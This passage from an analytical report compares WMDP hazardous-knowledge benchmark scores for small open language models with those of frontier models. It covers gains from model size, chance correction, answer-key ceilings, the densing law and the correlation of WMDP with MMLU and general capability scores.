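The three biology scores reported for Zephyr-7B range from 64.2% to 65.5%, and its cybersecurity scores range from 42.9% to 44.6%. These differences may be due to chance, since they are smaller than the margin of error in one test of 7-billion-parameter models, which is about 2.6 points in biology and 2.2 in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues report the highest biology score. If it predates the April 2024 revision, the innocuous questions removed then may have raised it slightly.

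*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives biology scores for two other models that are close to those in the table of 78. Mistral 7B v0.3 scores 67.5%, compared with 67.6% in the table, and Llama 3 8B scores 71.0%, compared with 72.9%.

Scores for **Llama 3.1 8B** are less consistent. The instruct version scored 73% in biology and 46% in cybersecurity, while what is apparently the base version scored 68.3% and 69.8% in biology and 41.0% and 44.2% in cybersecurity. Llama 3.2 3B similarly scored 66% in biology for the instruct version and 62.3% for what seems to be the base version. Instruction training may therefore raise biology scores by three or four points, but no source here tested both versions of a model in the same set-up, so the difference could also come from the prompts or software.

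The two apparent base scores for Llama 3.1 8B also differ, by 1.5 points in biology and 3.2 in cybersecurity. Chance may explain part of the gap, because Ashuach and colleagues scored only half of the questions and kept the other half for tuning their method. This raises the margin of error to 3.6 points in biology and 3.1 in cybersecurity, which nearly covers the differences. But the set-up must also differ, because Ashuach and colleagues report 61.2% on the full MMLU, while Ataee and Triantafillou report 66.3%. With 14,000 questions, chance accounts for less than a point on either score. The difference could be in the prompt, the number of worked examples or the precision of the weights, and it has probably affected the WMDP scores as well.

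**Gemma 2 9B** has the strangest score in the tables, 58% on cybersecurity. That is five points above Qwen2.5 7B, ten above the similarly sized Yi-1.5 9B, and one above Llama 3.3 70B, which Dombrowski and colleagues measured at 57%. A model with 9 billion parameters could in principle be that good, but this is a single score from a paper with its own test procedure. It is better left out of any comparison until someone repeats it with the standard method.

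Scores can differ more between instruct versions of one model than between papers. The table of 78 models includes four instruct versions of Gemma 7B: Google's original and 1.1 update, and one each from the outside projects Zephyr and OpenChat.

| Instruct version of Gemma 7B | Bio | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Google's original | 56.1 | 38.0 |
| Zephyr | 60.3 | 41.2 |
| Google's 1.1 update | 66.4 | 40.6 |
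| OpenChat | 69.0 | 45.9 |

The biology scores span a range of 13 points, and all were measured the same way. Google's original version probably handled this kind of bare question badly, so the test did not measure all of its knowledge; training a model to hold conversations is unlikely to teach it much virology. Scores for models derived from Mistral 7B are closer together, from 63.0% for Mistral's first instruct version to 68.4% for OpenChat's. The two versions of Phi-3-mini, which differ mainly in how much text they can process at once, are 3.7 points apart in biology and 4.7 in cybersecurity.

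Anyone who cites "the score of Gemma 7B" should therefore say who made the instruct version that was tested. A low score from one version is weak evidence that the underlying model lacks the knowledge.

### The gain from doubling a model's size

To compare sizes fairly, it helps to express the gain in points per doubling of parameters. If a family's small model has N₁ parameters and scores s₁, and its large model has N₂ and scores s₂, the gain per doubling is

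(s₂ − s₁) / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

Llama's biology score rises from 57% to 73% between 1.2 and 8.0 billion parameters. That is 16 points over 2.74 doublings, or an average of 5.8 points per doubling. The table gives the same calculation for five families, each measured by a single source.

| Family | Parameters | Bio, points per doubling | Cyber, points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 1.2 to 8.0 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
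| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 to 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 to 7.7 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2.5 to 8.5 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3, 128K | 3.8 to 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The median gain is 6.2 points for biology and 3.7 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity gains are fairly consistent, while the biology gains vary by a factor of three.

Some of that variation is noise. For Llama, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 1.3 points per doubling in biology and 1.1 in cybersecurity. The choice of version matters more, because one odd score can decide the result when a family has only two models. Gemma's biology gain is 5.4 points per doubling with Google's original instruct models and 10.0 with the 1.1 update. For Phi-3, replacing the 128K versions with the 4K and 8K ones hardly changes the biology gain but turns the cybersecurity gain of 4.2 into a small loss.

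Three model families include a middle size, which splits their size range into two steps. Qwen2.5's first step starts at 0.5 billion parameters, where it scores 51% in biology and 34% in cybersecurity.

| Family | Step | Bio, points per doubling | Cyber, points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.2 to 3.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama | 3.2 to 8.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 to 4.0 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
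| Qwen1.5 | 4.0 to 7.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 to 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

In all three families, the biology gain shrinks from the first step to the second, while the cybersecurity gain grows. For Llama alone, the change is well within the noise. The agreement between families makes the pattern more believable, though three families is a small sample. If the pattern is real, most of the easy gains in biology come below about 4 billion parameters, while cybersecurity knowledge keeps increasing beyond that. Biology scores don't always rise steeply at the smallest sizes. Qwen1.5 gains only 1.1 points per doubling in biology between 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters.

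These gains are in line with research on other kinds of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests factual knowledge in models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, reports that scores rise by about 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, or 4.8 per doubling. It also finds that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in the scores of mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41% for active parameters, which supports sorting the tables here by total parameters.

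In all these comparisons, the developer may have trained its larger model on more or better text than its smaller one, so the gain per doubling may include the effect of the data. *Neurograf v1* (2026) avoids this problem with five Romanian language models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. On a Romanian quiz, the score rose by 19.6 points for every tenfold increase in size, or 5.9 per doubling. Size alone can therefore produce gains as large as those in the WMDP table. Here too, the gain shrank at larger sizes. The score rose from 51.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 61.4% at 3.2 billion, but only to 65.0% at 6 billion. One possible reason is that the largest model was trained on just 22 tokens per parameter, compared with 791 for the smallest.

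### Differences between families

Size explains only part of the differences between models. Dombrowski and colleagues measured Llama and Qwen2.5 in the same way, so the two families' scores can be compared directly.

Among the smallest models, Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 67% in biology and Llama 3.2 1B scores 57%. The Qwen model is a quarter larger, but at the rate Llama's scores rise with size, that should add only about two points. Qwen2.5 1.5B also matches Llama 3.2 3B in both biology and cybersecurity with less than half the parameters.

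At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen's biology lead over Llama nearly disappears. Qwen scores 75% and Llama 73%, and the margin of error on the difference is 3.4 points. In cybersecurity, Qwen leads by 53% to 46%, which is more than twice the margin. Qwen therefore clearly outscores Llama in biology at one size and in cybersecurity at another.

Release date matters even more than model family. Qwen1.5 1.8B, released in February 2024, scored 45.2% in biology, while Qwen2.5 1.5B, released seven months later with slightly fewer parameters, scored 67%. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, released nine months apart, the biology score rose from 55.0% to 72.9% and the cybersecurity score from 35.1% to 47.7%. At the rate in the table above, Llama's biology gain would have required about three doublings in size.

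The two Qwen scores come from different papers, so differences in method could explain part of that jump, but probably not a large part. The papers have no Llama model in common, but they report similar scores for two closely related ones: 72.9% and 47.7% for Llama 3 8B in one paper, and 73% and 46% for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, in the other. The Llama 2 comparison comes from a single paper, so it doesn't have this problem.

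The lack of scores for 2025 and 2026 is therefore a serious problem. If one generation of models can gain 18 points or more in under a year, the 2024 scores are a poor guide to how Qwen3.5 4B or Gemma 4 E4B would score. Extending the trend would be no more reliable, because biology scores in the mid-seventies leave less room for such large gains, and developers may have changed their training data.

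### The size at which models beat guessing

All the models in the tables score above chance on both parts. The lowest scores are 45.2% in biology and 32.8% in cybersecurity, while random guessing rarely scores much above 27%.

Models must start to beat guessing at a size below 1 billion parameters, because Qwen1.5 0.5B, the smallest of the 78 models, scores 43.1% in biology and 31.5% in cybersecurity. The exact size is unknown without scores for still smaller models.

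For cybersecurity, though, "above chance" can mean very little. A score of 31.5% corrects to only 8.7% after allowing for guessing. A stricter line would be a raw score of 40%, which corrects to 20%. In biology, half a billion parameters are already enough to pass it. In cybersecurity the size depends on the family and its date:

- **Qwen2.5** reaches 41% at 1.5 billion parameters.
- **Llama 3.2** reaches 40% at 3.2 billion.
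- **Phi-3-mini** reaches 40.5% or 45.2%, depending on the version, at 3.8 billion.
- **Qwen1.5** is still at 37.9% with 4 billion and reaches 42.3% with 7.7 billion.
- **Gemma 1.1** is at 35.3% with 2.5 billion and reaches 40.6% with 8.5 billion.

Llama 2 7B doesn't reach it. Size doesn't guarantee even a modest score. IBM's Granite 3B, which is specialised for writing code, scores 29.2% on cybersecurity, less than the general-purpose Qwen model with a sixth as many parameters.

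### Why biology scores are higher

Every small model with both scores does better in biology than in cybersecurity, usually by 20 to 27 points. The gap grows as biology scores rise, and is only 10 points for Qwen1.5 1.8B and 12 for Qwen1.5 0.5B, two of the weakest models. Correcting for guessing widens the gap. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's scores fall from 73% in biology and 46% in cybersecurity to 64% and 28%.

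The sources here were not designed to explain this difference, but their data allow a rough test of one explanation. If small models do badly in cybersecurity because they were trained on too little code, models with extra training on code should do much better. The source of the table of 78 also gives results for models specialised in coding, and five of these have a general-purpose relative of about the same size.

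| Coding model | Cyber | General relative | Cyber | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 43.4 | Gemma 7B | 38.0 | +5.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 38.0 | Llama 2 7B | 35.1 | +2.9 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 42.0 | Gemma 1.1 7B | 40.6 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 41.3 | DeepSeek LLM 7B | 40.5 | +0.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 40.9 | Qwen1.5 7B | 42.3 | −1.4 |

The average gain from extra training on code is about 2 points, and the largest gain is inflated by the low score of Google's original Gemma. A shortage of code in training therefore seems to explain little of a 20-point difference. This is a crude test, though, because ordinary code contains little about attacks. Extra training on biology doesn't raise biology scores much either. BioMistral 7B scores 1.9 points more than Mistral's first instruct model, and OpenBioLLM 8B scores 3.9 points less than Llama 3 8B.

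Another explanation is that the cybersecurity questions are harder to process, since many include code or network records. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* reports that Llama 2 7B took 28 milliseconds per biology question and 132 per cybersecurity question on the same hardware. Processing time depends largely on the length of the text, so the cybersecurity questions are probably much longer. A small model may lose track of a long listing, or it may need several steps of reasoning, which the letter method doesn't allow. This explanation is plausible and would fit the way cybersecurity gains grow with model size, but it remains a guess. Anyone with a model's answers to each question could test it quickly by scoring the questions with and without code separately.

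A third possibility is that the internet has more text about the biology in WMDP than about the attack techniques. *LABEL* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested Qwen2.5 models on five-option questions about what drugs treat and when patients must not take them. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 50.8% at 7 billion, while accuracy on warnings rose only from 22.2% to 23.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Wikipedia names 17% of the uses in that test but only 7% of the warnings, so the models did better on the facts that people write about more. WMDP-Cyber scores do rise steadily as models grow, so any such effect there is at most a milder one, and no source here has counted how often the relevant facts occur in training data.

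The difference could also come from the questions themselves. For instance, the wrong options in the biology part may be easier to rule out without the relevant knowledge. However, the little evidence available on question quality suggests that the questions may make the difference smaller. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that people checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. The paper describes these 20 as more basic than the rest. If they are also easier, they raise cybersecurity scores, and the difference would be larger without them.

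## How far small models fall below frontier models

Qwen2.5 7B has the highest scores of any small model with figures in both subjects, but it is still 15 points below Grok 4.6, the frontier model used here, in biology and 37 points below it in cybersecurity. Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% in biology and 90.1% in cybersecurity, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The two models are almost two years apart, so these gaps reflect age as well as size.

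### Frontier scores and who publishes them

xAI is unusual among leading developers in publishing WMDP scores for its best models. It has done so since its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), with further figures in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from an outside test in *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), which assesses models for use in science.

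| Model | Score published | Bio | Cyber | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 82.2 | | Li and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | 87 | 79 | xAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Oct 2025 | 83.7 | 60.1 | *SciTrust 2.0* |
| Grok 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 87 | 84 | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | Apr 2026 | 91 | 91 | xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | Aug 2026 | 90.9 | 83.2 | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | 90.0 | 90.1 | xAI |

xAI measured its own models, but an outside group found cybersecurity scores in the same region. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises tests by Concordia AI on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The top WMDP-Cyber score in those tests rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in the year to autumn 2025.

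A limited search found no WMDP scores for the 2026 flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Google published some in 2025, since *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) used its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card as a source for a chart of WMDP results. Ho and Berg reviewed what eight companies had disclosed about biological risk by June 2025. Anthropic had reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently reported none.

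Developers mostly report other tests instead of WMDP. In biology, these include the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of research tasks. Anthropic also ran a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan, and OpenAI has an unpublished test of practical know-how. In cybersecurity, several developers publish results on CyberGym, which requires models to reproduce known software flaws. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) takes competitors' CyberGym results from their own model cards, which isn't possible for WMDP if competitors don't run it. The UK AI Security Institute keeps its question sets private but reports that experts average 38% on its biology set.

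Ho and Berg say a developer might drop WMDP because its scores were already close to the top and because many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than a laboratory problem. Neither reason applies to a model with 3 billion parameters. As a result, few public tests now have recent scores for both small and frontier models.

Grok 4.6 may not be the strongest model available. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on five of the six coding tests in xAI's own card, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. This matters less on WMDP than it would elsewhere, because a better model could score at most 10 points higher than Grok 4.6.

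### Three measures of the gap

Let S be the small model's score and F the frontier model's, both in percent. There are three simple ways to compare them:

- **Points:** F − S
- **Raw ratio:** S / F
- **Chance-corrected ratio:** (S − 25) / (F − 25)

The original 2024 comparison is dated but illustrates the calculation. A later version of Li and colleagues' paper gives biology scores of 63.7% for Zephyr-7B, slightly less than the 65.5% listed earlier, and 82.2% for GPT-4, a gap of 18.5 points. The raw ratio is 63.7 / 82.2 = 0.77. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score gives a corrected ratio of 38.7 / 57.2 = 0.68.

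A program that picks answers at random would have a raw ratio of 0.30 to GPT-4, but a ratio of zero once scores are corrected for guessing. Differences in percentage points are the easiest measure to check against a margin of error, but they don't reflect that losing 15 points is a larger loss for a model at 40% than for one at 90%. The corrected ratio is the best choice for a single figure.

Here are the same calculations for four small models from 2024 against Grok 4.6. The small models' scores are those of Dombrowski and colleagues.

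| Small model | Bio, points | Bio, raw | Bio, corrected | Cyber, points | Cyber, raw | Cyber, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 37 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 44 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 49 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 54 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Qwen2.5 7B's corrected ratios are 0.77 in biology and 0.43 in cybersecurity, each with a margin of about 0.04 either way from the choice of questions. The difference between them is far too large to be chance. This 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 has roughly three-quarters of frontier models' measured knowledge in biology and less than half in cybersecurity.

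In biology, too, most of the gap between small and frontier models is above human level. Three of the four small models beat the 61% human baseline that xAI lists for WMDP-Bio. xAI adds that such baselines probably understate how well experts would do on questions about the exact topics they have worked on.

### What else is in the gap besides size

Part of the gap comes from how the models were tested. The small models had to answer with their first token, while Grok 4.6 ran at a high reasoning setting and could work through each question first. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 6.2 points in the test described earlier. If it raised Qwen2.5 7B's WMDP-Cyber score by the same amount, the gap would be 31 points instead of 37.

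When Alibaba released Qwen2.5 7B in September 2024, the best cybersecurity score in Concordia AI's tests was about 69%, only 16 points above Qwen2.5 7B's. As a rough estimate, more than half of today's cybersecurity gap between that model and the frontier has opened since then.

The frontier score also varies between models. Grok 4.5 scored 83.2% on WMDP-Cyber, less than both the older Grok 4.20 (91%) and the newer Grok 4.6 (90.1%). Chance explains a difference of only about 2 points. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 belong to the same model family and share a pretraining cutoff of January 2026, so the difference between them probably comes more from later training or the test set-up than from new knowledge. Measured against Grok 4.5, Qwen2.5 7B's corrected ratio in cybersecurity would be 0.48.

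Large open models help separate the effect of size from the other causes. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a coding model, with three larger models, and Ataee and Triantafillou tested Qwen3-32B. Parameter counts are totals, in billions.

| Model | Parameters | Bio | Cyber | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 81.5 | 60.1 | Ataee and Triantafillou |
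| CWM | 32 | 78.1 | 63.6 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 | 86.3 | 61.4 | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 | 86.4 | 70.5 | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 | 83.2 | 69.0 | Meta |

In biology, the best of these models scores within 4 points of Grok 4.6. In cybersecurity, all of them score about 20 points or more below it, including two with at least 400 billion parameters. Size therefore doesn't fully explain a small model's low cybersecurity score, because much larger models also scored low until recently.

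Grok 4.6 scores the same in cybersecurity as in biology, so the cybersecurity questions can't have a much larger share of faulty answer keys that would explain why small models do so much worse on them. Something else makes these questions hard for most models but no longer for the best ones. The need to reason over long pieces of code, suggested earlier, can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-120b and CWM also reasoned before answering and scored just over 60%.

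### How a ceiling compresses the gap

Errors in a test's answer key limit how high any model can score. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts faulty test questions into three kinds: ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key, and grading faults. It cites an error rate of up to 5% in GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems. Correcting that test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

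A small extension of the guessing formula shows what wrong keys do to WMDP scores. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, and the key is wrong on a share w of the questions, scattered at random. When the model knows the true answer, it gets the mark only if the key is right. When it guesses, it matches the key a quarter of the time whether the key is right or wrong. Its accuracy is then

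a = k(1 − w) + (1 − k) / 4 = 1/4 + k(3/4 − w)

If 5% of questions have a wrong answer key (w = 5%), a model that would score 100% under a perfect key scores 95%. A model that can answer two-thirds of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 71.7% instead of 75%. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks from 25 points to 23.3. An ambiguous question with two defensible answers lowers a strong model's score about half as much as a wrong key does, because the model will pick the expected answer about half the time.

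The chance-corrected ratio doesn't change, because subtracting 1/4 from both scores leaves k(3/4 − w) for each model, and the factor (3/4 − w) cancels. This holds only if models either know the answer or guess, and if faults are no more common among hard questions than easy ones. Even so, it is another reason to prefer the corrected ratio.

Once a frontier model has no questions left to get right, further progress no longer raises its score, and any gain by small models narrows the gap. Biology benchmarks seem close to this point. xAI reports that between Grok 4.5 and 4.6, scores rose 9.6 points on practical LAB-Bench questions and fell 7.4 points on an open-ended test of laboratory protocols. The WMDP-Bio score changed by 0.9 points, which is within the noise.

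Nobody appears to have published an audit of WMDP's answer keys, so the score a flawless model would get is unknown. Grok 4.20's 91% suggests that it is at least about that high, unless the model saw the questions and official answers in training, which is possible because the test has been public since 2024. The outside check of 128 cybersecurity questions mentioned earlier doesn't help, because a harmless question can still have a correct answer key. If WMDP's error rate matched GSM8K's, a flawless model would score 95%, only 20 points above Qwen2.5 7B in biology.

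Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, made WMDP-Bio harder without writing new questions by presenting the questions in pairs and adding more answer options. Both changes lowered the scores of the more capable models, which leaves room to measure further progress. These scores need their own chance correction (with eight options, guessing yields 12.5%) and don't belong in the same table as ordinary scores.

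### Whether the gap is closing at a fixed size

Because frontier models keep improving, the table compares models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a fixed reference, GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scored 82.2% in biology.

| Small model | Released | Bio | Points below GPT-4 | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 55.0 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Zephyr-7B | Oct 2023 | 63.7 | 19 | 0.68 |
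| Qwen1.5 7B | Feb 2024 | 62.1 | 20 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 72.9 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sep 2024 | 75 | 7 | 0.87 |

The gap to GPT-4 narrowed by 20 points in 14 months. Including Llama 2 7B exaggerates this change, because its chat version handled bare multiple-choice prompts badly. From Zephyr-7B onwards the improvement is 11 points, which is still a clear gain at constant model size.

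Frontier scores in biology had little room to rise and have gone from 82% to about 90% since GPT-4, so small models have probably narrowed the gap. In cybersecurity, scores at 7 to 8 billion parameters rose by 18 points between Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, from 35.1% to 53%. Over the following year, the top score in Concordia AI's tests rose by 19 points. Unless small models improved faster after 2024, they haven't been catching up in cybersecurity, but scores for 2025 and 2026 are missing, so we can't tell whether they did.

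### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes that language models' capability per parameter grows exponentially. It measures this as capability density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to do equally well, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

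The researchers estimated the density of open base models released at different dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest values:

ln(density) = A × time + B

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports a doubling time (ln 2 / A) of about 3.3 months, from a fit to 29 models. Taken literally, this would make a 7-billion-parameter model from August 2026 equal to one of nearly a trillion parameters from September 2024.

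The paper proposing the law acknowledges its limits. Density is a relative measure, because nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, and the estimates rely on widely used benchmarks, which have faults. The line also follows the best models of each date, so a typical new model may fall below it. The law's proposers expect it to hold for a considerable period, but it is a fitted trend and its formula doesn't guarantee that.

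In the earlier tables, doubling a model's size raises its WMDP score by a median of 6.2 points in biology and 3.7 in cybersecurity. Dividing a score gain at fixed size by the median for that subject gives a rough number of equivalent doublings.

| Comparison | Months | Doublings predicted | Bio | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Zephyr-7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

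The improvement from Llama 2 roughly matches the rate the law predicts, but the improvement from Zephyr-7B is slower, at about half the predicted rate in biology. Two comparisons ending in the same model are not conclusive, but they suggest that WMDP scores for models of a fixed size were rising quickly in 2023 and 2024.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no clear improvement over time in how well open models of a given size recall obscure facts. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month after controlling for size, which was indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have predicted 1.29 points a month. The paper's explanation is that skills such as reasoning can be compressed, whereas a fact such as the year a museum opened has to be stored, and a model can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of such facts per parameter. Better training can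 free some space for facts by making everything else more compact, but it can't remove the limit.

WMDP probably falls between the two. Its questions need specialist facts, but the model only has to recognise the right answer among four, and it can sometimes rule options out by reasoning. Much of the material also comes from scientific and technical writing, which a developer can add to the training data. A small model could therefore improve quickly for a few years by using its parameters more efficiently, then slow down.

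Qwen3-32B's scores are a hint that this slowing may have begun. Alibaba released the model in April 2025, seven months after Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5's gains per doubling of parameters continued from 7.6 to 33 billion, a 33-billion-parameter model would score 82% in biology and 64% in cybersecurity with no progress between generations. Seven months of progress at the densing law's rate would raise these scores to 89% and 75%. Qwen3-32B scored 81.5% and 60.1%. Ataee and Triantafillou's set-up may be a little harsher than Dombrowski and colleagues', since it gives Llama 3.1 8B scores 2 to 3 points lower, but that difference is too small to explain the shortfall from the higher prediction in either subject. This is weak evidence about later small Qwen models because it relies on a long extrapolation and a single model.

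## Whether the scores follow general knowledge tests such as MMLU

Hazardous-knowledge scores closely follow scores on general knowledge tests. Across 43 small models from 2023 and 2024, the correlation with a general score that averages MMLU and ten other tests is 0.89 for WMDP-Bio and 0.81 for WMDP-Cyber. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

This gives some support to the claim that WMDP mostly measures a model's general capability. If it measured nothing else, a low WMDP score would usually just mean that the model is weak, and anyone who already had the model's MMLU score would not need to run WMDP.

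### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence in *Safetywashing*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had also led the work on WMDP. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, since a company could present those gains as progress in safety.

The researchers first built a capability score from 12 tests, including MMLU, medical exam questions, school mathematics and several common-sense tests. They rescaled the results of each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models, and took each model's sum as its capability score. This score accounted for 78% of the variation in results among base models and 71% among chat models.

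The study used 27 base models and 26 chat models, with half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Twelve of the base models and eleven of the chat models have 1 to 10 billion parameters. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues computed a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two scores and ignores how far apart the models' scores are.

They inverted WMDP accuracy because they scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. Their figure of −92.5% for biology therefore means that more capable base models answer more of the questions correctly. The table reverses the sign and adds MMLU for comparison.

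| Test | Correlation with capability, base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.83 |

WMDP-Bio correlates with the capability score about as closely as MMLU does, even though MMLU is one of the score's 12 components. WMDP scores also correlate with training compute, at 0.91 for biology and 0.86 for cybersecurity among chat models whose compute is known or estimated.

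These correlations come from models that differ in size by a factor of several hundred, and almost any knowledge test will distinguish a 0.5-billion-parameter model from one with 180 billion. They are weaker evidence of whether a general test can distinguish two 7-billion-parameter models.

A limited search found no later study that repeated the WMDP analysis. The closest is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On one measure, a model's ability to recognise harmless behaviour, the correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20, which shows that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. WMDP's correlations are based on only slightly more models than that.

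### The same test on small models

The ideal data would be MMLU and WMDP scores for many small models, all from one source, because mixing sources adds error. For Gemma 2 2B, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists an MMLU score of 52.2%, while Ashuach and colleagues reported 46.3%. The papers in the earlier score table that report both scores cover only a few small models each.

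*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* has the best substitute, a table of 78 models, 43 of them in the size range. The table's "utility" figure, called the general score here, is the average of 11 tests, including MMLU. Most of the others test common sense, simple science or reading. The paper doesn't calculate correlations, but readers can do so from its scores.

On a plot with the general score along the bottom and WMDP up the side, the 43 points form a rising band. The straight lines that fit them best are

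WMDP-Bio = 1.465 × general score − 27.0

WMDP-Cyber = 0.788 × general score − 7.0

with all scores in percent. A model's residual is its actual WMDP score minus the score on the line. Llama 3 8B has a general score of 62.8, so the biology line gives 65.0. Its actual score is 72.9, and its residual is +7.9.

| Result for small models | Bio | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
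| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 95% interval, if all 43 models were independent | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 95% interval, if only the 13 families were independent | 0.66 to 0.97 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| Correlation after removing the effect of size | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Correlation among the 31 models with 6 to 9 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Typical distance from the line, in points | 3.5 | 2.7 |

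The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation that the line accounts for, which is 79% in biology and 65% in cybersecurity.

**The intervals.** To find the uncertainty of a correlation r from n models, convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert both ends back. A correlation of 0.9 across 15 models has a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.97. The lower end would mean that the general test accounts for half of the variation in WMDP, and the upper end for nearly all of it.

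The formula assumes that the models are independent observations, which is far from true here. Seven of the 43 are versions of Mistral 7B, so they share most of what they learned in pretraining. Models from one developer also tend to share training data and methods. The 43 models belong to 13 families, and treating each family as one observation gives the wider intervals in the table. The correct width is probably between the formula's and the wider one, because a 2-billion and a 7-billion model from the same developer each add some separate information.

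*Safety, or Just Capability?* deals with the same problem by resampling whole developers instead of single models. For one correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, this gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Anyone who publishes a correlation between WMDP and MMLU should also resample by developer, or at least recalculate the correlation with each developer left out in turn.

Larger models tend to do better on every test of knowledge, so size alone could make WMDP and general knowledge scores rise together. One way to remove the effect of size is to fit each score against the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlate the residuals. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) applies the same kind of correction when it compares how 80 base models handle different kinds of text.

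For the small models, correcting for size lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.81 in biology and from 0.81 to 0.66 in cybersecurity. The 31 models of nearly equal size give similar figures. Size explains some of the link, but among models of the same size, those that are better in general still tend to have higher WMDP scores. Better or longer training is a likely reason, since it would raise both general ability and WMDP scores.

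### What separate MMLU subjects add

MMLU may predict WMDP scores better than the broad general score does. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to 14,042 MMLU questions. They concluded that the total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts, not how well it reasons. WMDP-Bio is closer to a pure recall test than WMDP-Cyber, which may be why it has the higher correlation.

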